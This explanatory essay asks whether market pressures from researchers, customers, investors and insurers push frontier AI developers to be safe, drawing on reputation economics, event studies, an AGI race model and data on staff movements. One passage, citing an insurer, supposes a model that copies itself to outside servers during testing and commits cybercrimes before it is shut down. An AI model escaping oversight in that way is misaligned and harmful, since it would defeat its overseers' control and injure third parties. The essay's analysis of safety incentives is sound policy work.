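# Talent, customers, investors and insurers as pressures on AI developers to be safe

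## What does it mean to say that markets reward safety?

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability. Few companies do this, mainly because training costs so much. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, told the journalist Ezra Klein in 2024 that training a leading model cost about $100 million, and that he expected the cost to reach $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026 (*KleinAmpdei Transcript Truncated*, a blog's repost of the interview). In a March 2025 public interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*), he counted between three and five companies that had been able to build such models, all of them American until the Chinese firm DeepSeek caught up.

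A safety practice here means a step that lowers the chance or size of harm from a model at some cost to the developer, such as asking outsiders to test the model before release, guarding it better against theft, or delaying its launch. Some people in the industry hope the market will make up for this cost. In that case, researchers would rather work for the careful company, businesses would rather buy from it, investors would fund it, and insurers would cover it cheaply, so its rivals would have to become careful too. How reasonable this hope is depends a good deal on who gets hurt when a developer skips a practice, and on whether those people do business with the developer.

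### What a safety practice costs

Salaries are the most obvious cost. Anthropic has employed an interpretability team since early on to study what happens inside a model and why it produces its outputs. Amodei told the CFR audience that this work had no commercial value for roughly its first four years and that Anthropic published all of it for others to use.

Delaying a release can cost a developer far more. Anthropic finished training the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022. According to *Inside Anthropic*, Billy Perrigo's 2024 profile for TIME, chief executive Dario Amodei chose to keep testing it internally, partly because he feared that a release would start a race. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. Perrigo estimates that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Looking back, Amodei thought it was probably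 right but "not totally clear-cut".

A developer also loses sales when its model refuses requests. At the Council, Amodei gave the example of a user who claims to be taking a virology class at Stanford and asks how to make a particular plasmid (a small ring of DNA that biologists use to carry genes). The model has to recognise that a student would be unlikely to need this. Stricter refusals make the model less likely to help a terrorist, but they also turn away honest biologists, who may switch to a competitor. Amodei thought that Anthropic could block a very narrow range of tasks without hurting the product commercially. That may be true for biology, but a developer loses more sales as it refuses a wider range of uses.

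### Harm to customers and harm to everyone else

Customer harm falls on the buyer or user of a product. Amodei gave Klein the example of a model that writes code with a serious security bug for a customer. The customer suffers the loss, has a fair chance of tracing it to the model, and can switch to another supplier, so even a developer with no interest in the public good would want to fix the bug.

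Third-party harm falls on people who neither made nor bought the product. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that in mid-February 2025, days before the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that without the right safeguards the model could help someone create bioweapons. The victims would have had no part in the sale of the model. An accountant who pays for the model sees no benefit from the safeguard, and might notice it only when it blocks a legitimate request. Economists call harm that a transaction imposes on outsiders an externality, and they usually expect buyers and sellers to do too little about it, since neither suffers it.

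Most claims that the market rewards safety start from harm to customers rather than harm to other people. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has said that no customer asks for "a less safe product", and has compared the company's reporting on its models to a carmaker's crash tests. *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*, which quotes her, reports that more than 300,000 startups, developers and companies use Claude, so she is presumably describing something she hears often. But a crash test mostly measures how well a car protects the people inside it. The risk from bioweapons is closer to the risk a car poses to pedestrians, and drivers may or may not be willing to pay extra to reduce that.

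Dario Amodei seems to accept the point. He told Perrigo that Anthropic mostly runs like a normal business, and that its legal form lets it "do the right thing" when its work affects people outside the transaction. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its board may weigh a stated mission against returns to shareholders. Here he is relying on that legal form, and hardly at all on customers, to protect third parties.

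Some practices benefit both customers and outsiders. A model that reliably stays within its instructions is more useful to the customer and less dangerous to everyone else. The difficult cases are practices that benefit only outsiders.

### The race to the top

The race to the top is the claim that a developer which is both safe and commercially successful will push its rivals to match its safety practices. Anthropic's statement of its purpose and values, *Making AI systems you can rely on*, lists as one value to "ignite a race to the top on safety", so that developers have to compete over whose systems are safest and most secure. Anthropic adds that "the market agrees" about the importance of reliable and secure systems. Jack Clark, a co-founder who runs its policy work, made the commercial part of the claim more bluntly to Perrigo: "we will show in business that a safer technology makes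 more money".

Amodei, the main proponent of the race to the top, does not think the market's incentives favored safety to begin with. He compared his 2022 decision to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory in which two prisoners can each betray the other or keep silent. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but if both betray, they end up worse off than if both had kept silent. In the AI version, each developer gains by launching early, but all of them would be safer if everyone waited. Amodei told Perrigo that he wanted to change the ecosystem until the dilemma disappeared and everyone had an incentive to act well, so the race to the top is a plan to change the market's incentives.

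The first big attempt was the responsible scaling policy, Anthropic's safety framework (a published policy on which model capabilities are dangerous and what the developer will do when a model reaches them). In Anthropic's recorded conversation *Building Anthropic*, one of the co-founders says that he and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano began discussing the idea in late 2022. They first considered capping the size of models until researchers had solved certain safety problems, then settled on a series of thresholds, with tests at each one and stricter safety and security measures as models passed them. They decided that Christiano should design the scheme outside Anthropic because other companies would be less likely to adopt one that came from a competitor. Anthropic announced its own version within a month or two of his. Amodei told the Council that the other companies "all followed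 suit" within months. The policy originally included a pledge not to release models above certain capability levels without adequate safeguards, and Amodei hoped, according to Perrigo, that it would put pressure on competitors and eventually lead to binding regulation.

Amodei described the mechanism in most detail in a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*), using interpretability as his example. Recruits often came to Anthropic because of that research. He asked them to tell the companies they had turned down why, and after a while those companies had interpretability teams too. He thought some rivals were inspired by the work and others worried about looking less responsible than Anthropic. Either way, Anthropic lost its advantage and had to find something new that others were not yet doing, so the process continues only if some company keeps making the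 effort to be ahead.

On another occasion he listed the forces that he thinks push rivals to follow a leader on safety: the regulatory environment, the kinds of people who want to work at each company and, sometimes, the views of customers. He put customers last and with a hedge, though much of the public argument is about them. He added that nobody will want to copy the leader unless it shows that it can do well on safety without becoming less competitive.

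### From a safety practice to a rival's decision

Most of this pressure works through a developer's safety reputation, meaning what outsiders believe, rightly or wrongly, about how careful it is. A channel is a route by which that reputation can benefit or harm the developer. A channel can change a rival developer's behaviour only if outsiders can tell whether the rival follows a safety practice, some of them value that practice, those people have something to give the rival or withhold from it, and the loss is large enough to change its decisions.

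People at Anthropic describe the pressure from talent more concretely than the other market pressures. A researcher who cares about the risks can read what a company publishes and refuse its offer, which hurts the company if few others could do the job. Pay can also affect who joins. Amodei told TIME, in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on Being an Underdog*, that matching employees' donations of their shares to charity tended to attract people who cared about public benefit.

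Customers can refuse to buy. Business customers matter most, at least for Anthropic, since Amodei told the newsletter Big Technology that most of the company's revenue came from access to its models through software and from companies that build them into their own products. A business can question a supplier before signing a contract and go elsewhere if the answers are unsatisfactory.

Investors can withhold capital or ask for conditions, so a company that needs billions for its next model has to take their wishes into account. But investors may want less caution. Perrigo raised the possibility that large technology companies would invest more in Anthropic on condition that it changed its public benefit structure.

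Insurers promise to pay for certain losses, so they have a direct financial interest in knowing how careful a client is. They can charge a careless developer more or decline to cover it. This pressure disappears if the developer can manage without insurance, or if the policy excludes the losses that matter.

A channel stops working if any one link breaks. Visibility is difficult because even the developers cannot see everything. Amodei told the Council that nobody truly knows what a model can do until a million people are using it, and that testing beforehand offers no guarantee. If the company that built the model is unsure, a purchasing manager is in a poor position to judge. Value fails when the people with influence care only about their own losses. The possible victims of a bioweapon care a great deal, but they lack influence because they have no contract to cancel.

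The size of the loss also matters. Suppose, using invented numbers, that three more months of testing would cost a developer $500 million in sales, while skipping the tests would lose it recruits and customers worth $100 million. The developer would have a financial reason to skip the tests, even though outsiders would notice the lapse, care about it and act on it.

One way to change that sum is to make the practice cheaper. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, argued for this in an interview that Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2025. As a precedent, he cited animal welfare campaigners, funded by Open Philanthropy, the foundation he used to run, who asked grocers and fast-food chains to pledge to use only cage-free eggs. Companies often agreed after a handful of protesters turned up, because the bad publicity was unpleasant and the change was affordable.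 Karnofsky estimated adherence to the pledges at around 50%, maybe more. He thinks AI developers could adopt many similarly cheap measures without falling behind. The precedent is much weaker evidence that they would adopt expensive ones, such as a long delay to a launch.

### Rewarding a leader and moving a laggard

A laggard is a developer that has not adopted a safety practice that other frontier developers have. The term applies to one practice at a time, so a company can lag on outside testing while leading on security.

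The success of a safety-minded company doesn't necessarily put pressure on less careful rivals. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* reports that Anthropic went from no revenue to a run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of roughly $10 billion within three years, and that its valuation reached $380 billion by February 2026. These figures show that a company with a reputation for caution can prosper, but not that caution was the reason, because its models were also very good. Perrigo notes that Claude 3 was by some measures the most capable publicly available system at its release. The figures also don't show that any rival lost something by being less careful. In a market growing this fast, cautious buyers can go to one company and everyone else to another, and both companies can thrive.

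Recruitment can sort people in the same way. Karnofsky told Wiblin that if Anthropic slowed down, some competitors would be delighted, because they would have a better chance of winning and could more easily hire people who want to be at the frontier. He therefore rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the industry, since it assumes that everyone would prefer a slower race if the others slowed down too. He thinks many of the players either don't believe in the risks or are willing to run them.

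Karnofsky's view differs from Amodei's, even though both men work for the same company and defend the same strategy. If rivals privately wish they could be more careful, a modest reward might be enough to persuade them to be. If Karnofsky is right, rivals see little value in caution itself, so the reward has to outweigh everything they expect to gain by going faster. He still supports the race to the top as one of several ways a competitive developer can reduce risk.

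### Who expects what

Clark and Daniela Amodei are the most clearly optimistic that safety will sell, and she has described a market that partly regulates itself. Dario Amodei shares the strategy but has generally paired it with calls for regulation. He did so in an interview covered by Fortune (2025), where he contrasted the race to the top with a "race to the bottom".

Others expect competition to weaken safety practices. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, told Perrigo in 2024 that the voluntary policies at Anthropic and its competitors "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive". Some critics go further and argue that Anthropic's decision to build frontier models adds to the pressure it says it wants to relieve. Amodei has conceded that the pressure exists. When TIME asked whether it was responsible to rely on imperfect methods with so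 much at stake, he answered that he would prefer an ideal world but that the real one contains "a lot of economic pressure" from competition between both nations and companies.

A third view is that markets can help only where law supports them. Strait did not object to companies publishing their policies, but he wanted governments to build the rules around them so that developers would not set their own thresholds. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, similarly argues that pressure to be safer is different from ensuring that nobody acts unsafely. Karnofsky told Wiblin that he saw no way to reduce the risk from AI to a low level without government policy. Dario Amodei said on American television in November 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions (Rogelberg, 2025).

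Any such law has determined opponents. In August 2026 the investor David Sacks attacked the idea of a regulatory agency as "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American motor vehicle offices notorious for their queues. According to Fortune (2026), he argued that models would pile up waiting for approval and that the United States would put itself at a disadvantage to China, which would not accept the same constraints.

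## When does a good safety reputation pay for itself?

A developer that skips a safety practice saves money now but may lose some of its reputation later. Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s, mostly for sellers of ordinary goods such as used cars and household appliances. They found a fairly exact condition under which a careful seller earns more than a careless one, but that condition fails more easily than one might expect.

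### Buyers who cannot see quality

George Akerlof set out the basic problem in a 1970 paper on used cars. The seller knows whether a car is good or a "lemon", and the buyer doesn't. Buyers therefore offer a price that suits a car of average quality. Some owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars. The average quality of the cars still for sale then falls, and buyers lower their offers. In the worst case nobody sells a good car, although some buyers would have paid for one if they could have recognised it.

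A business choosing between two AI models can measure how well each one writes code but can't easily see how carefully each developer tested for dangerous capabilities, so it has little reason to pay more to the more careful developer.

Repeat business can discourage cheating, because buyers can remember who cheated them. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when this is enough to make firms keep their promises. They assumed that no court enforces any promise and that managers place no value on honesty for its own sake. They also assumed that if a firm cheats one customer, every customer knows by the next purchase and none trusts the firm again.

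Even the threat of losing future sales doesn't keep sellers honest if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of production. At that price a firm makes no profit on future sales, so it loses nothing when they disappear, and it can make a quick profit by selling a bad product as a good one. Buyers foresee this and pay only for the minimum quality they can check in advance. To keep a firm honest, customers have to pay it more than its costs, so that it has future profits to lose. Klein and Leffler trace the idea back to Adam Smith, who thought that goldsmiths and jewellers earned high wages because people trusted them with precious metals.

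The costs that matter here are the ones a firm could recover by leaving the business. Money already spent on something useless elsewhere doesn't count, so a firm that has spent heavily in this way can have a lot to lose even when its overall profits are small. This probably gives frontier developers more reason to protect their reputation for safety. They can't recover the money they spent training a model, and if customers leave, they lose the income that was supposed to repay it.

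Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, worked out how large the extra payment must be. The reasoning is easy to follow in an earlier draft, Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*. Let c(q) be the cost of making a good product and c(q₀) the cost of making the worst one that the market allows. A firm with a good name can keep making the good product forever. Or it can "milk" its reputation by selling the worst product once at the good product's price and then leaving the market. The two plans are worth the same when the price is

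p(q) = c(q) + r × [c(q) − c(q₀)]

where r is the interest rate per period. The premium over cost, in other words, is the interest on the money that the firm could save by cheating.

A new firm has no reputation and has to sell good products at the price of bad ones until customers learn to trust it. In Shapiro's equilibrium, the higher price it charges later exactly makes up for this early loss, so a firm with a good reputation makes no extra profit over its whole life. Jack Clark's claim that safer technology makes more money is therefore stronger than what this theory implies.

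### The condition, with numbers

For a developer thinking of skipping a safety practice, the same reasoning gives a simple test. Skimping does not pay when

d × Q / r > S

S is the one-time saving from skipping the practice. Q is what a good safety reputation earns the developer each year through higher prices, extra customers, easier hiring, or cheaper capital and insurance. The discount rate r measures how much less the developer values money next year than money today. The chance that outsiders find out is d. Q/r is the value today of earning Q every year forever, since Q/(1+r) + Q/(1+r)² + … = Q/r.

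If buyers notice true quality only with probability d, the formula for the premium in Shapiro's draft becomes r/d times the saving, which can be rearranged to give the test above.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer could save $300 million by skipping a safety practice, its reputation is worth $50 million a year, and its discount rate is 10%. The table shows what the developer stands to lose under different assumptions about discovery.

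| What happens after the developer skimps | Expected loss in today's money | Better choice for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders find out at once, for certain (d = 1) | $500 million | Stay careful |
| Outsiders have a 30% chance of finding out (d = 0.3) | $150 million | Skimp |
| Outsiders find out for certain, but six years later | about $282 million | Skimp |
| Outsiders find out at once, and forgive after five years | about $190 million | Skimp |

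With these numbers, the developer stays careful only if the chance of immediate discovery is above 60%. If the chance is 30%, its reputation would have to be worth more than $100 million a year, twice as much as before, for it to stay careful.

Shapiro treats slow discovery, forgiving customers and hidden defects as versions of one problem, because each has the same effect as a higher discount rate. He gives safety features as an example of something customers may fail to notice even after buying the product. A safeguard against a rare disaster must be among the hardest to judge, since a developer that left it out may look just like one that included it until the disaster happens. Guarantees only partly solve this. Shapiro mentions a washing machine that is guaranteed for one year but that its buyer expects to last ten, which leaves the maker plenty of room to cut quality.

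Klein and Leffler note that a firm gains more from cheating when ignorant new customers keep arriving, as in a fast-growing market, or when old ones forget, so the premium has to be higher. Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, concluded that reputation works imperfectly at best, because it rewards good work only after a delay.

The condition is easier to meet if outsiders can inspect a developer's work, which raises d, or if the law sets a minimum standard, which lowers S. Shapiro found that a higher minimum standard reduces what a firm can gain by cutting quality while trading on its reputation, so a smaller premium is enough to deter it. In the invented example, suppose a law required two-thirds of the practice, so that skipping the rest saved only $100 million. A 30% chance of discovery would then be enough, because the expected loss of $150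 million exceeds the saving. This is a fairly good economic argument that markets promote safety best where law supports them. Shapiro also took into account that a minimum standard harms buyers who would have preferred the cheaper product it removes.

A developer may also share its reputation with its rivals. Klein and Leffler point out that if buyers can't tell which firm made a bad product, every firm in the industry loses sales, and the one responsible bears only part of the loss. Trout (2025), who works for an insurer of AI risks, raises this worry about AI in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* He compares a possible AI disaster to Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident at an American nuclear power plant that damaged the reputation of the whole nuclear industry. If the public blamed AI in general for such an accident, careful developers would bear some of the losses caused by one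 that had saved money on safety.

### Which harms cost a company its good name?

All of this assumes that the buyer suffers when quality is low. When the harm falls on third parties, Q may be close to zero, and then the developer's decision wouldn't change even if discovery were certain. The best evidence on whether buyers and investors actually behave this way comes from other industries.

Economists usually estimate the loss of reputation with an event study. They measure how far a company's share price falls when bad news comes out, after allowing for movements in the overall market, and treat the fall as investors' estimate of the total cost. Then they subtract fines, damages and other direct costs, and call the remainder lost reputation. This corresponds roughly to Q/r in the condition above, the loss to a company once it has been caught.

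Financial fraud does costly damage to a company's reputation. Karpoff, Lee and Martin's *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008) examined all 585 cases that American federal authorities brought against companies for misstating their accounts between 1978 and 2002. The companies lost 38% of their market value on average when the news came out. About a quarter of that loss was investors correcting a price that the false accounts had inflated, and about 9% was expected legal penalties. The remaining two-thirds, more than seven and a half times the legal penalties, was lost reputation, meaning that investors expected lower sales and higher costs of financing and contracting.

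The same method produces a very different result for pollution. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies lost value when they broke environmental law, but that the losses were about as large as the legal penalties. According to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova, the study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with documented fines for 148 of them. Share values fell by an average of 1.69% at the first report of an allegation and 1.58% at the announcement of formal charges. When cases that first became public at settlement were excluded, lost reputation made up about a fifth of the fall in value, and this reputational loss was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Companies lost more value when the eventual fine or damage award was larger, but the kind of harm made no clear difference.

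Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis and confirmed the result. They then applied the method to newer cases, where share prices fell less and the reputational penalty was still insignificant on average. The newer cases matter because the original sample ends before social media and before most funds took an interest in companies' environmental records, and either change might have increased the penalty.

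Airline crashes fit the pattern too. In 1989 Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney reported that airlines lost market value after crashes that were their fault, but not significantly after other crashes. An airline's customers are its passengers, so they have an obvious reason to avoid a careless airline.

The main difference seems to be whether the victims trade with the company. A company that deceives investors will need to raise money again next year, and will pay more for it. People who live downstream of a factory may never buy anything from it. Karpoff and his co-authors give the same explanation. Their fraud study found larger reputational losses at companies that relied more on implicit contracts, the unwritten understandings that business partners depend on.

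The comparison has flaws. Researchers measure lost reputation as the loss that remains after they subtract the costs they can estimate, so errors in those estimates change the result. Investors also learn something about management's honesty from fraud that they may not learn from a chemical leak. And share prices around an announcement reflect investors' expectations, which could miss a slow loss of customers. But these problems would have to be very large to close the gap between two-thirds of a 38% loss and an amount that researchers can't distinguish from zero.

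The fraud results are also less encouraging for AI than they first appear, because markets punished fraud harshly but only after somebody with legal powers had found it. The government had pursued every case in the sample, and American law required the companies to keep accurate accounts that investigators could check. Nobody knows how many frauds went undetected. Karpoff and colleagues compared the number of enforcement cases with the number of companies that restated their accounts, and very roughly estimated the chance of being caught at 40%, or 80% if half of the restatements were innocent.

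Trout draws the same distinction for AI, and he expects market forces to discipline developers much better for harm to customers than for harm to third parties. One of his examples of customer harm is an AI coding agent that introduces a bug into a customer's core technology and causes widespread shutdowns. For third-party harm, he imagines a model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. His view fits the event studies, but the categories overlap, since the shutdowns in the coding example could also hurt many people who had never dealt with the developer.

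An accident that hurts outsiders may frighten customers if they take it as a sign that the product is unreliable. A bank might reasonably hesitate to give a model access to its systems if that model had broken into someone else's. (A later section covers how the market responded to the AI incidents of 2026.) In the pollution cases, investors apparently gave little weight to any such connection and reacted mainly to the expected fine, so the pressure they put on companies mostly reflected the legal penalty. Where the law sets no penalty, or the company couldn't pay it, that pressure is weak.

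### The cost of delay in a race

Even when customers care about a harm, AI developers face a cost that the older models mostly leave out. A carmaker that spends three more months on testing loses three months of sales, but a frontier developer may believe the same delay would lose it the chance to be first to a technology worth far more than its current business.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models this situation. Firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which makes it more likely to reach AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom", an existential catastrophe. The paper assumes that being first is enormously valuable and that doom would hurt every firm, including those that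 had stayed out of the race.

More competitors make the race more dangerous because, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, the firms together put more of it into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, that this challenges the assumption that more competition produces better outcomes. Trout, reviewing the economics of accidents, similarly reports that reputation does less to keep products safe as the number of firms grows or as their products become more alike. He notes an exception when customers can easily switch between products, since firms may then compete for them by improving safety, sometimes more than is efficient. For this to happen, customers must be able to see the improvement and must want it.

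The paper finds that a firm can expect to gain from reaching AGI only below a "critical market size". Above that size the expected value is negative, but firms race anyway. An example with invented numbers shows how racing can still be rational. Suppose that winning is worth 100 to a firm if all goes well, that doom would mean a loss of 1,000 for every firm, and that the chance of doom is 20% whoever wins. The winner can expect 80 − 200 = −120, so every firm would prefer that nobody reached AGI. But if a rival is going to reach it anyway, a firm that stays out can expect −200, so it does better to race and try to win.

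This would explain how the head of an AI company can sincerely warn about a catastrophe and still hurry to develop the technology that might cause it. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan analyses why the United States and China are likewise speeding up investment in AI while acknowledging that it could end in global catastrophe.

In this model, more money for each firm always brings AGI closer, but its effect on safety depends on whether the number of competitors exceeds the critical market size. With few competitors, a richer firm can spend more on safety as well as speed, and the risk of doom may fall. Past the critical size, more money makes the outcome more dangerous. Investors who fund a careful developer may therefore make the race safer or more dangerous, depending partly on how many rivals it has.

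The race also makes the reputation condition harder to meet, in two ways. First, it makes S much larger. If the $300 million practice also takes three months and lowers the developer's chance of winning a $100 billion prize by one percentage point, the lost chance is worth another $1 billion, so skipping the practice saves $1.3 billion. To keep the developer careful, its reputation would have to earn more than $130 million a year if discovery were certain, and more than about $433 million a year if the chance of discovery were 30%. Second, a developer that expects the race to be over in three years may ignore what its reputation would earn after that. A premium of $50 million a year for three years is worth only about $124 million today, too little to outweigh even the original $300 million saving.

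The model gives some support to the idea of a race to the top, but because of how competitors react, not because customers pay for safety. If one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors have less to fear from being overtaken, so they should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Bueno de Mesquita suggests that firms may support industry-wide rules for the same reason. This is close to Dario Amodei's picture of developers caught in a prisoner's dilemma they would like to escape.

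A leader's promise to slow down works only if its competitors believe in the danger. In the model, the benefit of safety is a lower risk of doom, so a developer that thinks this risk is practically zero would put everything into speed, however cautious its rivals became. If Holden Karnofsky is right that many in the industry either think this way or accept the risk, the promise would mostly influence developers that were already worried.

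## Do researchers choose safer employers, and does that hurt the others?

A developer that doubts AI is dangerous would still have a reason to be careful if enough of the people it needs to build AI preferred careful employers. Researchers do move between developers, and some have said they moved because of safety. It is much harder to tell how many others moved for that reason, or whether any developer became safer to keep researchers.

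### Why a few researchers could have leverage

Few people have experience training frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that Zeki Data, a British firm that follows the careers of technical staff, found 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Presumably only a fraction of them could lead work on a new frontier model.

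In *What makes people say no to a $100 million job offer?* (MacLellan, 2025), Ajay Agrawal, who studies the economics of AI at the University of Toronto, explains why companies compete so hard for these researchers. He expects one model to win most of the market, as Google did in search. The most popular model also gets the most feedback from users, which helps it improve. A slightly better team could therefore win a far larger business.

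When an employee leaves, a developer can lose more than that person's work. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* mentions interrupted projects, unsettled colleagues and the expense of recruiting again from the same small pool. Colleagues may also follow the person who leaves. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, hired 20 people from OpenAI before announcing her own company, according to Nolan's *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (2025).

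Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careless developer has to pay each of its 1,000 researchers an extra $100,000 a year, or $100 million in total. If outsiders were certain to notice, pressure from researchers alone would be enough to protect the $300 million safety practice in the previous section's example. If the practice also slowed the developer in a race, protecting it would take $130 million a year, and pressure from researchers alone would not be enough.

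The pressure on developers also depends on which researchers care about safety. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) suggests that the people working to make AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight. If only they are willing to leave over safety, a careless developer loses few people and may still release its next model on time. Researchers have much more leverage if the engineers who train the models would leave too.

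### Jan Leike's move to Anthropic

The clearest individual case is Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to keep future, more powerful AI systems under control. He resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic the same month. Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, notes that his new job sounded almost identical to the old one. Since the jobs seemed so similar, his opinion of the two employers probably mattered a great deal.

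Even Leike may have left partly because he could do his own research better elsewhere, since OpenAI had not given the superalignment team the resources it had promised. For a safety researcher, that motive is hard to separate from wanting a safer employer.

Lazzaro took the move as a sign that commitment to safety might become important in the competition for staff. But OpenAI disbanded the superalignment team after Leike and its other leader, Ilya Sutskever, resigned, and it had little trouble hiring other people. Zeki estimates that its research and engineering staff has grown by about 97% a year.

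### What the figures on staff movements show

The most widely quoted figures come from a May 2025 report by the venture capital firm SignalFire. The firm used public LinkedIn profiles to see how many employees were still at each company two years after joining. Anthropic had kept 80%, Google DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, the Anthropic employees in this group had joined between 2021 and early 2023, when the company was still small.

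SignalFire also reported that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. The ratio for DeepMind was nearly 11 to 1.

The retention figures are only weak evidence that people stay with the safest employer. Anthropic's and DeepMind's retention rates were just two percentage points apart, and the data come from LinkedIn, where people enter their own employment dates, sometimes inaccurately. DeepMind also reportedly used noncompete clauses, which temporarily bar departing staff from joining a rival and may have discouraged some from leaving. The figure for Meta covers the whole company because its AI division has no separate LinkedIn profile. SignalFire left out xAI and DeepSeek because they were too new.

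The flow ratios are also easy to misread because they depend partly on company size. Suppose Firm A has 4,000 engineers and Firm B has 1,000. If 80 engineers move from A to B in a year and 10 move from B to A, the ratio is 8 to 1. But the 80 are 2% of A's engineers and the 10 are 1% of B's, so an engineer at A is only twice as likely to switch as one at B. SignalFire doesn't mention adjusting for company size when it describes its method, though it does say that DeepMind's larger and longer-serving team explains some of the movement.

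These figures are now old, and the next edition, SignalFire (2026), did not update them for individual developers. Nolan published Zeki's newer figures in August 2026, and the table shows them beside SignalFire's retention rates.

| Developer | Staff still there after two years (2025 report) | Hires per departure | Annual growth in research and engineering staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
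| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 64% (whole company) | 3 (2025) | not reported |

A fast-growing company will have a high number of hires per departure even if its staff are no more loyal than anyone else's. Suppose two companies each start the year with 100 researchers and lose 10. To grow by 152%, the first must hire 162 people, or about 16 per departure. The second grows by 27% and must hire 37, fewer than four per departure.

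But growth probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The table's figures imply that Anthropic lost about 7% of its starting staff in a year and OpenAI about 21%. This estimate is rough because the growth rates are averages over several years and the hiring ratios cover only 2025. Still, people seem to leave Anthropic less often, though the reason is unclear.

In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind was hiring about 12 people for every one who left. That figure later fell to about two. A developer in that position may lose some of its best people and have to pay more for replacements, but it isn't running out of researchers.

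### Safety, money or something else?

Departures from DeepMind cast some doubt on safety as the main reason people choose an employer. Of those who left over twelve months, 25% joined Anthropic, 21% joined Meta and 14% joined OpenAI. If safety were the main attraction, Anthropic's lead over Meta, which was recruiting aggressively with cash, would probably be much larger. According to The Pragmatic Engineer, Anthropic and OpenAI also both hire most from Google and Meta, so employers with quite different safety reputations are attracting people from the same places.

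Five current and former DeepMind employees gave Nolan reasons for the departures, including rivals' pay, low morale and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. They also mentioned frustration with Google's position in the AI race. Someone who leaves because their employer is falling behind pressures it to go faster, which is the opposite of the pressure that a race to the top depends on.

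Research freedom mattered too. DeepMind had built its reputation on scientific breakthroughs, and some researchers disliked being asked to work on products. SignalFire likewise attributed Anthropic's success to autonomy, flexible work, clear career paths and Claude's popularity among developers, and did not mention safety.

The financial explanation is difficult to rule out because Anthropic's shares turned out to be so valuable. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned* (Fore, 2026) reports that when Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million. An estimated 598 employees, not counting the founders, were each worth at least $100 million. Stakes differed widely between early and recent recruits, and nobody joining in 2023 could have known the eventual price. But people who hoped for something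 like this had a good reason to join and stay even if they cared nothing about safety.

Meta's recruitment drive in 2025 tested how many researchers money alone could attract. MacLellan reports that multiple sources confirmed signing bonuses of $100 million and annual pay packages of at least that much. Meta reportedly offered Andrew Tulloch, a researcher at Murati's company, $1.5 billion over at least six years, although Meta disputed the figure. Many people accepted Meta's offers, but Tulloch and some others turned them down that summer.

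The refusals do not prove that researchers put principle above pay. Agrawal, who had spoken to some of the people involved, found that many expected their shares in a smaller company to be worth more than the offer. Others told him they cared more about their employer's mission and believed their work could shape the future of civilisation. Anthropic said that people chose it for its commitment to safety and its research quality, but it had an obvious interest in saying so. MacLellan approached Tulloch and several others who had reportedly refused, but none would talk.

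In the summer of 2026 a source told Axios that Amodei was concerned about new people coming for the money and not the mission. This rests on a single unnamed source, but the worry is plausible. The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI's biggest salaries* relayed the reply that Anthropic itself paid the most.

Anthropic tries to find out what its candidates care about. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the company asked one applicant how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero. Other applicants remembered a more general question about sacrificing revenue for safety. A contributor to Blind, an anonymous forum for employees, said they had answered that they would not be happy, and thought the interviewer disliked the answer. Some candidates pay thousands of dollars for coaching before such interviews, so they have the motive and the means to learn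 what to say.

A better test would measure how much money researchers would give up for a safer employer. An experimenter could ask them to choose between pairs of hypothetical job offers that differ in pay, shares, computing power and safety practices. Their choices would show, for example, whether outside testing before release was worth $10,000 or $1 million a year to them. No published study appears to have done this with frontier AI researchers.

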